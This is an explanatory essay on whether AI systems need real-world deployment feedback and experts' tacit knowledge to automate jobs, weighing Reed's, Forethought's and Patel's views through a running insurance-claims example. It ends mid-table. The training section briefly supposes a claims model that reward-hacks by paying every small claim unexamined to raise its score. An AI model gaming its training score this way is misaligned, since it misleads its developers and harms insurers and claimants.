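# Deployment feedback, tacit expertise and the pace of AI automation

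## How AI systems learn a job, and what the written record leaves out

AI companies train their systems on text, recorded examples of people at work and simulated tasks, most of which they can assemble before any customer uses the product. Can this training make a system good at most jobs, or does the system also need feedback that comes only from real use and knowledge that experts have never written down?

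How fast AI could take over whole occupations depends partly on how models learn. Insurance claims adjusters are a useful example. They investigate claims, decide whether the policy covers the loss and work out how much the insurer should pay. Suppose a householder reports that a leak has ruined the kitchen floor. The policy covers damage from a burst pipe but not from one that has dripped for months, so the adjuster has to find out which happened.

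### Text, demonstrations and practice

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine what it writes. It is trained on a very large body of text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment), and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Training reduces a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The penalty is about 0.7 if p was one half and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of them help with prediction. Its training text will include insurance law and textbooks on damp, but few adjusters' working files, because insurers do not publish them.

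A demonstration, also called a "trajectory", is a step-by-step record of someone doing a task. Training on demonstrations can use the same arithmetic as training on text. The program adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to the recorded next step, given the steps before it. Because the model learns to imitate what was recorded, training it on a careless adjuster's demonstrations makes it careless too.

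In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task and receives a score, and the training program adjusts it towards what scored well. In one common version, the model attempts the same task many times, and the program makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Developers run this process in a training environment, a simulated workplace or task with automatic scoring. Because the model isn't copying human examples, it can find methods better than any that a person has shown it. But the score can reward the wrong behaviour. A claims model that earned points for closing files quickly could learn to pay every small claim in full without examining it. This would be reward hacking, which means raising the training score without doing what the developer wanted it to measure. Scoring the model on its agreement with past human decisions would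 no longer reward that shortcut, but the model would then learn the human adjusters' mistakes along with their skill.

All these methods change the model's parameters. A model can also learn from instructions and other material in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. If the insurer added the claims manual and twenty closed files to the input, the model would handle the next claim differently with its parameters unchanged. According to *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, in-context learning already needs much less data than training from scratch but still has some large weaknesses. The model loses what it learned when the text leaves its input, though it can retain part of it by keeping good notes and rereading them.

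Continual learning is a model's lasting improvement from its own work after release. Notes allow a little of this improvement. A fuller version would update the model's parameters as insurance claims came in, much as a junior adjuster improves with experience.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought distinguishes three ways a developer can run short of data. Data quantity is how much the developer has of a kind of material already in its archive, such as closed claims files. Data quality is how well the material demonstrates a skill, and a developer can raise it by discarding sloppy files or paying the best adjusters to work through hard cases. Data coverage is whether the material shows the skill at all. In Forethought's example of a financial model in Excel, a training set may hold many finished spreadsheets but no record of the steps an analyst took to build one.

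An insurer's claims archive also leaves out the adjuster's reasoning. Each file holds the claimant's form, some photographs, the decision and a letter, but not how the adjuster got from the photographs to the decision. Even ten million such files would not include it. A model might infer some of the reasoning, for instance by finding that claims with tide marks on the skirting board tend to be refused. It can do so only where the file contains what the adjuster saw, and an adjuster who walked round the whole house may have photographed only half of it.

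Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Current models do poorly on it compared with people. Forethought gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. Models master it from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and pieces of code, and the original paper alone would not be enough. Better sample efficiency can make up for a shortage of data. A learner as efficient as a human trainee could perhaps manage with a few dozen recordings of adjusters at work where a present-day model would need thousands, but it still couldn't learn from work that nobody recorded.

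### Knowing more than one can tell

Some of what an adjuster knows is missing from the archive because nobody bothered to write it down, and some because she couldn't write it down if she tried. The second kind is usually called tacit knowledge, which is what a skilled person can do or judge but cannot fully put into words. The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell".

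Polanyi had worked through the argument a few years earlier in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist can keep her balance without knowing how she does it, even if her theory of it is entirely wrong. Medical students learn lists of symptoms that are useless to them until they have practised at the bedside. The British police kept a file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness of a suspect, but the picture was still only one clue among others.

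Motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, but Polanyi argued that they are always incomplete, because a person who has learned all the fragments must still discover the knack of coordinating them. On his account, teaching works because the pupil's own effort supplies what the teacher's instructions leave out. This seems right about a manual compiled from observation. His argument has less force against a machine trained on recordings of the work, because the machine also learns the missing part through practice, and nobody has to put it into words.

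The economist David Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, used Polanyi's remark to explain why computers had not taken over some jobs. A conventional program reproduces a work process step by step, so a programmer must first understand every step. Computers displaced workers in bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production, which follow rules that people can write out in full. People kept the tasks they understand only tacitly, such as organising a closet or developing a hypothesis. These tasks are common at both ends of the pay scale, in professional and managerial work and in cleaning, cooking and care. Sales, office, production and operative jobs, which sit in the middle, fell from 60 per cent of American employment in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012. Autor did not attribute the whole decline to computers. He also named trade, offshoring and weaker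 unions, and noted that the causes are hard to separate. The pattern roughly fits a claims office, where software has long been able to calculate the payment while a person judges the floor.

Autor saw two ways round the obstacle. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the machine needs little judgement, as in warehouses where robots carry whole shelves across a level floor and people do the picking. Or they can let a machine infer the rules from examples. Any definition of a chair by its features will exclude some chairs or include some tables, but a program trained on enough labelled pictures doesn't need a definition. In 2014 computer scientists disagreed about how well learning from examples would work. Some expected it to match human ability as databases and computing power grew, while others suspected that it would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. Progress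 since then has favoured the optimists on many tasks. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026), a set of lecture slides for MIT students, still distinguishes AI from traditional computing by the difference between tacit and explicit knowledge.

AI systems no longer need people to state every rule. Expert systems, the leading AI programs of the 1980s, ran on if-then rules that experts had to supply, whereas language models store knowledge implicitly in their parameters, as Cheng (2026) notes in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. But AI systems still need examples. Autor's chair program required a vast set of labelled pictures, and a claims model requires cases that record both what the adjuster had in front of her and what she did.

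### Why knowledge stays tacit

How hard it is to get such examples depends on why the knowledge is tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins sorted the reasons into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. It may stay unspoken because there is too much to spell out, or because someone is keeping it secret. Often the person who has it does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins calls this "mismatched saliences" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers. For example, an insurance adjuster may have noticed that a certain local plumber is vague about dates on invoices.

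Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle, and an adjuster has some of it if she can tell how long a floorboard has been wet by how much it gives. Collective tacit knowledge is held by a society or group. It includes the rules of a language and whatever lets a cyclist get through traffic rather than just stay upright. In the claims office, it includes the shared sense of what counts as a fair offer.

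Collins thinks people could in principle make relational knowledge explicit a bit at a time, and somatic knowledge explicit by building a machine that performs the same task. He sees no way to make collective knowledge explicit by small steps from present science, though he allows that some genius may one day explain the social life on which it rests. In one of his examples, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

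The kinds of tacit knowledge feel alike to a learner because they usually occur together and all require spending time with someone who knows. Collins's first paper, on how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, did not separate them. Collins later concluded that much of what those scientists had to learn in person was relational. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to extract expertise, because it suggests that a good share of what looks like intuition is information nobody thought to mention. A study of laser builders cannot establish how large that share is among claims adjusters.

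Researchers still disagree about whether machines can have tacit knowledge. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) review the debate in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously by drawing on collective knowledge that forms when small groups of experts talk, and that language models cannot currently access this knowledge. Budding argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in another philosopher's sense, which concerns a model's internal structure rather than its membership of a group. Collins and Thorne's objection is at least partly about data coverage, since the conversations are not in the training text. Recording them would weaken the objection but might not remove it, because a group's standards change, and a model trained on last year's conversations would also need this year's.

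### The kitchen floor again

An insurer that wants a model to handle the leak can look for the knowledge it needs in four places. The easiest is the manual, which states that the policy covers a sudden escape of water but not gradual seepage, lists the documents the claimant must send, and requires a manager's approval for any payment above, say, £10,000. A model can learn all this in training or read it at the start of each claim, but it isn't enough to determine whether this particular pipe burst or dripped.

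In an interview, the adjuster could explain how she tells. She might say that she looks for tide marks and swollen skirting, and that she rings the plumber before she rings the householder. Getting experts to state what they know, by interview, prompting or thinking aloud, is called elicitation. Cognitive task analysis is a family of structured interview and observation methods for uncovering the decisions behind skilled work. Elicitation suits relational knowledge best. The risk, as with Polanyi's cyclist, is that the adjuster may sincerely describe a method she does not use.

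A recording of a claims adjuster's screen would capture things she would never think to mention. She opens the photographs before she reads the claimant's statement, enlarges the corner behind the dishwasher, checks the date on an invoice, drafts an offer and lowers it after a telephone call. This demonstration shows how she got from the evidence to a decision, which the written record leaves out. It doesn't show her reasons, anything she noticed without clicking, the smell of the room if she went there in person, or whether her decision was right.

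Nobody has that last piece of knowledge on the day. It emerges some months later, when a builder lifts the floor and finds rot that must have taken years to develop, the householder wins an appeal against a refusal, or the repair costs twice what the adjuster had set aside. This is not tacit knowledge, and even a skilled interviewer could not elicit it on the day, because the event that reveals it has not happened yet.

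Old claim files record the outcomes of decisions that human adjusters made, so a model trained on them can still make errors that the adjusters did not. If it gives photographs more weight than a person would, claimants may discover this and start sending photographs that make their claims look stronger, a problem the developer could not have foreseen from the old files. Deployment feedback is information about an AI system's performance that comes only from using it in real work. Some of it arrives within the hour, when a supervisor corrects a draft or a claimant rejects an offer. The final cost of a claim is known much later, and some errors rarely come to light because householders seldom report overpayments. If claims take six months to settle, and the developer waits to see how one version's decisions turned out before training the next, it can produce only two versions a year, however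 much computing power it has. A large part of the dispute over whether AI must enter real use to keep improving concerns how much of this waiting developers can avoid.

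## Arguments over whether AI must be deployed to keep improving

An AI company could try to avoid waiting for feedback from deployment by improving its systems almost entirely in-house. AI systems already help write the code and run the experiments used to develop their successors. If they took over AI research completely, each generation could build a better one, and the company might have a system able to do almost any job before selling it to any customers. The forecast scenario *AI 2027* describes something close to this. It predicts systems that far outperform the best humans at every cognitive task about a year after AI fully automates coding.

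In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research. But he expects superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in every field, to come only through slow and expensive use in the real economy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. If a company improved its models against its own tests, the scores would rise faster than the skills they were meant to measure.

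### Practice, and too little to practise on

Reed starts from the claim that skill needs practice. Leading models are very good at some things and poor at others, and he thinks this unevenness follows their training data. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. Mechanize says each one takes a single engineer a week and targets one weakness observed in a leading model. Reed argues that if practice in one area carried over well to others, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now, after more than a year of heavy investment in reinforcement learning.

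The Mechanize example is weaker evidence than it looks. A company may pay for a week of an engineer's time because that is the cheapest way to fix a fault this quarter, even if a better general method would fix it a year later.

Reed then argues that models have little training data for most tasks. The internet is full of advice about running a company or winning a board game, but it holds few step-by-step records of anyone doing either. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the finished work is text and public archives hold a great deal of it. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, developing AI coding with today's talent and computing power would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most occupations are in that position now.

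That is probably too pessimistic about the claims office. Without the internet, a model would have had to learn English from scratch, but a model handling its first claim for a leaking pipe has already learned English, insurance law and a fair amount about damp. It has yet to learn how an adjuster uses that knowledge.

The economist David Hugh-Jones had made a similar case the previous autumn in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), on the blog Wyclif's Dust. He separates "cognitive AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which can reason and learn as well as a person, from "economic AGI", which can do every job as well as a person. Even a very clever person who changes career needs years to learn the new one, so a system could reach cognitive AGI long before economic AGI. He doubts that tacit knowledge transfers widely, and asks whether a town planner's skills in Leeds would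 carry over to Bristol. For people, at least, most of them surely would, because a planner who moved between the two cities would need some months to learn the local politics but would not have to retrain.

The obvious objection to Reed's argument is that future models will need less data. Reed answers first that much of the apparent past gain in what models achieve with a given amount of computing may have come from better data, with better algorithms contributing less than people assume. His second answer is that even a vastly more efficient model could not learn from work that nobody recorded.

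A developer could try to make up for the missing experience by inventing a million leaks, complete with photographs and letters, and scoring a model on whether it picks out the burst pipes. Reed objects that the scores would depend on the developer's own idea of what a burst pipe looks like and how claimants behave. Automated researchers would have the same problem, because they would be judging success at work they did not yet understand. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that one popular benchmark's automatic grader accepts. The objection does not hold where a program can check the answer conclusively, as with a formal mathematical proof. It is strongest in jobs where only the eventual result shows who was right.

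### Knowledge that a market has yet to produce

Reed's other argument against simulation is more ambitious, though he admits he is less sure of it. He calls it "Hayekian", after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner can gather the knowledge an economy runs on, because it is scattered among millions of people and comes out only through what they buy and sell. Reed adds that Ludwig von Mises made the point first. Reed argues that people show what they want by what they accept, reject and pay for, so information about how they will respond to a product does not exist until someone offers it to them, and even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not supply it.

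He illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing strategies, but within minutes the other players' moves make his plans useless.

An insurer, for example, might start offering householders a choice between a small payment today and a full assessment in three weeks. How many take the money, and how many of those complain when more damage appears, depends on how people respond to a choice they have never faced.

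The argument establishes that some contact with customers is necessary, but not how much. Human newcomers know as little as an AI does about customers they have never met, and a new restaurant owner may learn a good deal from the first few hundred diners. Past behaviour also helps predict future behaviour, which is why market research is useful. And a large part of many jobs doesn't depend on preferences, such as determining whether a pipe burst or dripped.

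A related point, which Reed credits to the AI commentator Herbie Bradley, seems harder to answer. The arrival of AI may itself change the tasks, as when claimants learn which photographs get better results from an automated system. The developer would then need new real-world feedback after each change.

An AI agent's progress can be hard to measure when those around it are also adapting, as Luo and Li (2026) found in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*. They took a learning rule that an AI system had discovered by playing single-player games and gave it to simulated agents whose partners were also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07 points. But when they paired the trained agent with its original, untrained partner, the score was 0.12 points lower than before training, so the gain had come from the partner. With eight times as much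 training, the discovered rule outperformed a standard hand-designed method, even with unfamiliar partners, so the agent could still learn while its partners adapted. The simulated partners were far simpler than insurance customers.

### Forethought's three phases

Forethought agrees with Reed that AI companies will lack data on most real jobs, but disagrees about when they will need that data and how much they will need. It expects progress to come in three rough, overlapping phases.

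At first, companies keep scaling up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. Forethought thinks a shortage of data could plausibly delay this. There is plenty of code to train on but little data that shows good research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the researchers' work.

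The next stage is a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software with little new hardware. Forethought dates its start to the point when a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Because AI systems and humans have different strengths, together they might supply ten times as much intellectual labour as the humans alone. Forethought assumes that research output grows with the square root of this labour, since computing power also matters. Software progress would then be about three times as fast (√10 ≈ 3.2), and overall AI progress about twice as fast.

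The last phase is broad deployment, in which AI learns thousands of occupations from data about each. Forethought argues that by then AI will have a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person's, so each occupation will require only modest amounts of real experience. It suggests that such an algorithm could come from better training methods, stronger in-context learning, practice material that AI generates from a small amount of real data, or a new approach. Forethought's preferred version of in-context learning would let a model build internal representations that are richer than words, which might suit knowledge that an adjuster cannot put into words.

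Forethought concedes two slowdowns during the explosion, one of which it calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models depend on a large amount of human writing about current techniques such as the Transformer. When AI invents a replacement, no human writing about it will exist. AI systems might match human researchers on the old techniques but fall behind them again on the new ones. They could write their own textbooks, examples and exercises, but that takes time and computing power, and models often learn less from machine-written text than from human writing.

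The other slowdown comes from data quality. Once AI surpasses the experts who now supply the best demonstrations, it has to create examples better than any that exist, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one. Forethought expects this to be possible but harder.

Forethought argues that neither slowdown would stop progress from accelerating. If one advance would take four months and the next one month, and the lack of human data makes each take 50% longer, they take six months and six weeks. The second is still four times as fast as the first. Forethought would be surprised if the two slowdowns together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

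The arithmetic works because the delay is proportional to the length of each step. If every advance also needed a fixed six months of results from real claims, the two steps would take ten months and seven months, and no later step could take less than six months, however clever the researchers became. Forethought can reasonably assume proportional delays inside AI research, where a company can often see an experiment's result in hours or days. The assumption would fail for any part of AI research that depended on slow outside feedback.

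Reed thinks there are many such parts. He told the news site Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that AI research includes running enormous computing clusters, coordinating dozens of projects and manufacturing chips, and that much of the knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. Even if every worker at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, he expects the first months of recordings would not work and the company would have to try again. He thinks such problems could make the process take several years longer. In the same article, Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, counters that a data shortage is easiest to overcome in AI research, because programs can check much of the work and the experts are on site. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for leading AI developers, sees a limit even in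 AI research, because in some specialities only a few people in the world are skilled enough to design the tasks.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a difficulty that may be more serious. Researchers in a fast-moving field have to learn from few examples to keep their research taste up to date, since each new technique has only a short history. AI might therefore need human-level sample efficiency before the explosion could start, in which case it could not acquire that efficiency through the explosion. Forethought answers a similar objection by saying that humans would keep doing the parts of research for which data is scarce, while AI made up for its weaknesses with speed, numbers and constant checking. That is plausible for the early stages, but it means the company would still rely on human judgement in the work where the missing learning ability matters most.

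### Do learning algorithms transfer?

Forethought's case depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained to play chess can't play Go. But DeepMind's AlphaZero, which combined self-play with a neural network, mastered both games with the same learning algorithm, starting from scratch on each. The Transformer was developed for text but also worked for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, people now use learning abilities that evolved among hunters on the savanna to do string theory.

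So Forethought expects that a sample-efficient algorithm found using digital tasks would also work in a claims office or a hospital. It suggests developing candidate algorithms on some kinds of digital work, such as programming and mathematics, then testing them on very different kinds, such as a large online game or a government's antiquated computer system, and on a few real jobs. The human brain transfers to new kinds of work even though it evolved without any such tests.

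All these examples are successes that Forethought picked with hindsight. A fair test would also count the many algorithms that did well on the tasks researchers developed them for and badly on others. According to *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), moving a reinforcement learning algorithm from video games to robots usually takes substantial effort, expertise and computing power to adjust its settings. The problem may be temporary, since the paper offers a general algorithm called Dreamer as a remedy.

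The human example also supports Reed's argument. Evolution selected brains on real tasks, and he argues that a developer would need a similarly varied set of real problems to tell a good learning algorithm from a poor one. Human learning shows that a learner can go far beyond the conditions that produced it, but not that anyone could have found that learner in a simulation. AlphaZero and the Transformer are better evidence that simulation can produce such learners because both came from digital work, though most of the tasks they transferred to were digital too.

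An algorithm chosen for its scores on digital tasks may work elsewhere without being the best candidate for that work. Suppose a company creates 1,000 candidates and chooses the one with the highest digital score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Its expected advantage in real work is 3.2 × ρ standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between digital and real performance. With a correlation of 0.9, the company keeps nearly all the advantage (2.9). With 0.4, it keeps 1.3, which is still useful but much less than the test scores suggest. The company can learn how strong the correlation is only from results in real work.

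Recent experiments give some idea of how well such contests work. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents invent machine learning algorithms using one group of datasets, then tested the algorithms on datasets the agents had not seen. The agents' algorithms did somewhat worse than standard human methods on the unseen data, which suggests that they were overfitted to the original datasets. The best algorithm also varied from one dataset to another within the same problem. The agents used open models from 2025, so their general skill is out of date, but a stronger agent would not necessarily avoid this overfitting.

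Goldie and colleagues then used another model to improve an agent's instructions over thirty rounds. The agent worked on the same research problem every round in one version and on thirty different problems in another. They compared the results using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. On unseen datasets in familiar fields, variety raised the rating from 965 to 1067, a gap that corresponds to winning about 64 per cent of comparisons. In fields they had held back entirely, the rating rose only from 983 to 1024, and the margins of error overlap. Variety seems to help, but less so as the new task becomes more remote. Instructions tuned on five problems did best on the familiar fields' visible datasets but came third out of four on the hidden ones, so a developer who trusted the visible scores would have chosen badly, much as Reed warns.

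Gaspard (2026) ran a more direct test in *GREMLIN*. He trained a learning rule on sixteen artificial games whose workings came from random neural networks. Then he froze the rule and used it to train new agents on six games designed by people, including a moon-landing simulator and four Atari titles. On all six, these agents did better than agents trained with the untrained rule but worse than agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that human researchers published in 2015. On the moon-landing game, the average scores were −185 for the untrained rule, 47 for Gaspard's and 188 for DQN.

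On artificial games it had not been trained on, Gaspard's rule closed 96 per cent of the gap between random play and DQN. Its weaker results on the human games suggest that the artificial ones did not cover everything the rule needed, though too little training could also explain them. Gaspard did a single run of about 225 million steps, while a comparable rule developed on 57 Atari games took roughly 34 billion. The experiment shows that an algorithm can improve by training on invented tasks and that some of the improvement transfers to other tasks, but it does not show how far the method could go with more resources.

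Methods for improving an AI system may be easier to transfer to new fields than learning rules. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built agents that rewrite their own code, including the part that proposes the rewrites. The agents practised judging research papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot. The researchers then applied the part that proposes rewrites to a new field, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original, unpractised version typically made no gains in fifty attempts. The practised version made substantial gains, whereas the equivalent from an earlier self-improving system made almost none.

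The improvements that carried over included habits useful in almost any field, such as keeping a memory and tracking performance. Part of the gain came from giving answers in the required format, since the unimproved agent had scored zero because it did not do this. The agents could tell which rewrites worked in the new field only because human experts had already graded the mathematics answers. An insurer would have to supply equivalent grades for its claims.

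Transfer therefore gives a company good reason to do most of its search for algorithms on digital tasks. The company might still need some real tasks to choose the right algorithm, and Forethought does not claim otherwise. The two sides dispute whether a small number of real tasks would be enough. The experiments so far involve games and research exercises, so they cannot settle that question for ordinary jobs.

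### If AI learned as efficiently as people

If Forethought is right and companies develop an AI system that learns from as little experience as a person does, how much of Reed's argument would still hold?

If a machine could learn on the job as well as a person does, Reed's point about missing data would still be true, but it would matter much less. A trainee adjuster also starts with no record of how her office handles leaks. She sits beside a colleague, handles easy claims under supervision and becomes useful within months, and her work produces the missing data. If a machine could do the same, what Reed describes as a laborious passage through the economy would look more like an apprenticeship. AI companies would still have to persuade firms to use the machine and let it keep what it learned, which depends on the firms' incentives.

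Running more copies of the model would not shorten the wait for slow outcomes, such as rot under a floor. Human adjusters have to wait too, and they do the job well enough, so the delay need not keep AI from reaching ordinary human competence. It would matter more for a system meant to become far better than any adjuster, because the system would have no experienced person to copy and its unusual decisions could be judged only by their outcomes.

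Reed is mostly arguing about superintelligence in every field, and much of his case is stronger there. Forethought's comparison with human learners shows that a modest amount of experience can produce a competent worker, which is all that automating most existing jobs requires. But we can't infer from it how much experience would produce a drug designer or a general better than any in history.

Reed does not accept that AI researchers could develop such an efficient learner in the lab, because they would have no suitable set of problems on which to compare candidates. This objection again concerns selection, about which there is little evidence. His argument against rapid automation therefore depends mainly on this learner being hard to find. If a company did find it, the lack of written records would be a much smaller obstacle.

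### Patel and learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees with Reed that experience on the job is what matters, and with Forethought that a better learning algorithm could change everything. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), he said he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. He found them mediocre at tidying transcripts and choosing clips. Unlike his human editors, they did not improve over time, because they lost his preferences at the end of each session. He compared using written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and handing notes to the next.

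Patel also thought that once models gained the missing ability, continual learning, copies of one model could work in many occupations at once and combine what they learned, which human workers cannot do. The model would in effect be learning every job in the economy. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thought it could lead to something like superintelligence quite quickly, even with no further progress in algorithms. On this view, deployment is necessary, as Reed says, but need not be slow.

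By December 2025 Patel expected a more gradual process. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* predicts that some company will release a partial version of continual learning, that its rivals will copy it, and that human-level performance may take another five to ten years. He also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand copies to work as consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would rarely see anything the others had missed. He suggests that the gains might follow a power law. If errors fell in proportion to n^−0.1, where n is the number of copies, going from a thousand copies to a million would only halve the errors. The exponent is illustrative, because nobody has measured one.

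Patel gives two reasons to doubt that automated researchers will solve the problem first. AI companies spend heavily to train their models in particular skills, such as web browsing and building financial spreadsheets. He argues that this would be a waste of money if a system that could learn these skills on the job were close. He also finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover an algorithm that has eluded people for most of a century.

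Neither argument is decisive. Companies have products to sell in the meantime, and Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach a skill once if every customer will use it. As for the comparison with a child, evolution produced children without learning the way they do. AI systems that learn poorly but work quickly and in great numbers might likewise find a better learner by trial and error, provided they could recognise it.

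Patel's observation about the variety of small tasks is more persuasive. A biologist told him that part of her job was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was really a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn to do that. Patel answered that nobody would build a training programme for how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when a person picks such things up in passing. This is a problem for training models on one skill at a time, but not for Forethought's plan, which depends on developing a learner that would pick up small tasks the way a person does.

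At the start of 2026, views differed sharply on how soon AI models might be able to keep learning after release. Companies normally leave a model's parameters unchanged after release because retraining a network on new material tends to overwrite what it has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to the news article *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during the year. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, was unimpressed by a much-praised method from Google that reduced forgetting. He said a true solution would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and identify the problem it was solving. Google had not tested whether its method let models acquire new skills in real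 settings.

### Evidence that would move each side

Reed should change his mind if a learning algorithm that researchers had chosen using only software, mathematics and games learned an unfamiliar occupation, without adjustment, from about as many cases as a human trainee needs. Success in several unrelated occupations would be much stronger evidence than success in one, which might happen to resemble the tasks used in development. Clear evidence that reinforcement learning in one field improves performance in others for which nobody has built training environments would also count against his view, but less strongly. Reed says he has looked for such evidence and not found it.

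It would be evidence against Forethought's view if AI took over most AI research but the number of real examples needed to learn each new occupation hardly fell. So would new algorithms that kept improving on held-out digital tasks, if their ranking on those tasks poorly predicted their ranking in the workplace.

Experiments could now test some of this disagreement. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes measuring how much data contributes to improvements in AI software. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on the same data and see how much of the improvement remained. If most of it remained, Reed would have to give up his claim that better data explains the record of improvement. If most of it disappeared, Forethought would have less reason to expect that AI researchers working inside a lab could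 produce an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person.

For Patel, the test is whether a copy of an AI that has spent six months in a claims office does the work better than a new copy that has read the first copy's notes. If it does, the next step is to measure how much the AI learns from the ten-thousandth office that it hadn't already learned from the others.

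## Economic models of learning from use and of sharing expertise

Economists were studying how producers learn from experience long before AI companies hoped to train systems on data from their use. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright found that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe fell in proportion to N^(−1/3), so the eighth took about half as many hours as the first. Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, used such findings to build a theory of growth in which technical progress comes from experience of production, rather than from the passing of time as in earlier growth models.

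Arrow also drew on theories of how people learn. He concluded, according to John Geanakoplos in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, that learning comes from solving new problems, not from repeating old ones. An insurance adjuster would then learn very little from her hundredth dishwasher leak and a good deal from her first leak under a heated floor. Wright's airframes seem to be a counterexample, since the factories were building more of the same thing. If Arrow was right, a million routine claims could be worth less to an AI company than ten thousand odd ones.

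### Data as a by-product of sales

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, apply a similar idea to data. In their model, each firm chooses a method of working. Its product is better the closer that method is to the best one, which the firm cannot see and which drifts over time. Every sale gives the firm some evidence about the best method. For example, an insurer might choose how much weight to give to photographs, and each settled claim would help it choose better.

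Such a firm can have increasing returns at first, because more data improves the product, a better product sells more, and the extra sales bring more data. A newcomer can get stuck because it has too little data to improve its product and too few sales to collect more. It may have to trade at a loss for a while to collect data. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this with Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it made large profits. A firm may even give its product away in exchange for customers' data, as many app makers do. Farboodi and Veldkamp call this "data barter", and estimate that American GDP figures were 3 to 6 per cent too low each year from 2003 to 2018 because they left it out.

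Data alone cannot keep an economy growing in the long run, because the returns to more data diminish. Prediction errors cannot fall below zero, and part of every outcome is random. Data can sustain growth if firms also use it for research and development. This exception matters because Forethought expects the big gains to come from research into better learning algorithms.

Data also loses value as the world changes. Even a model that detected last year's fraudulent claims perfectly would need new data to detect this year's. Farboodi and Veldkamp measure a firm's knowledge, Ω, as one divided by its expected squared prediction error. If changes in the best method are permanent and have variance σ² in each period, the firm loses a share σ²Ω/(1 + σ²Ω) of its knowledge per period. With σ² = 0.1, a firm with Ω = 1 loses 9 per cent and a firm with Ω = 10 loses half. No firm could carry more than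 10 units into the next period, however much it knew.

The model describes firms that use data to forecast variables such as demand and costs, and the paper acknowledges that some of its predictions follow directly from its assumptions. The model helps identify which forces matter for AI, but it cannot be used to estimate how strong they are.

### How fast the loop could run

A simpler version of the loop makes it easier to see when learning from use would speed up and when it would slow down. Let D be the data an AI system has gathered in use, and A its capability. Suppose A = D^a, where a measures how much capability rises with data. Suppose also that data arrives at the rate A^b, because a more capable system gets more work. Then

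dD/dt = A^b = (D^a)^b = D^(ab).

Dividing both sides by D gives the proportional growth rate, D^(ab−1). If ab is below 1, this rate falls as data accumulates, so growth slows in percentage terms although D keeps rising. If ab equals 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If ab is above 1, growth accelerates until the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Starting from D = 1, the three cases separate quickly:

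| ab | Formula for D | D at time 1 | D at time 1.9 | D at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | (1 − t/2)^(−2) | 4 | 400 | infinite from time 2 |

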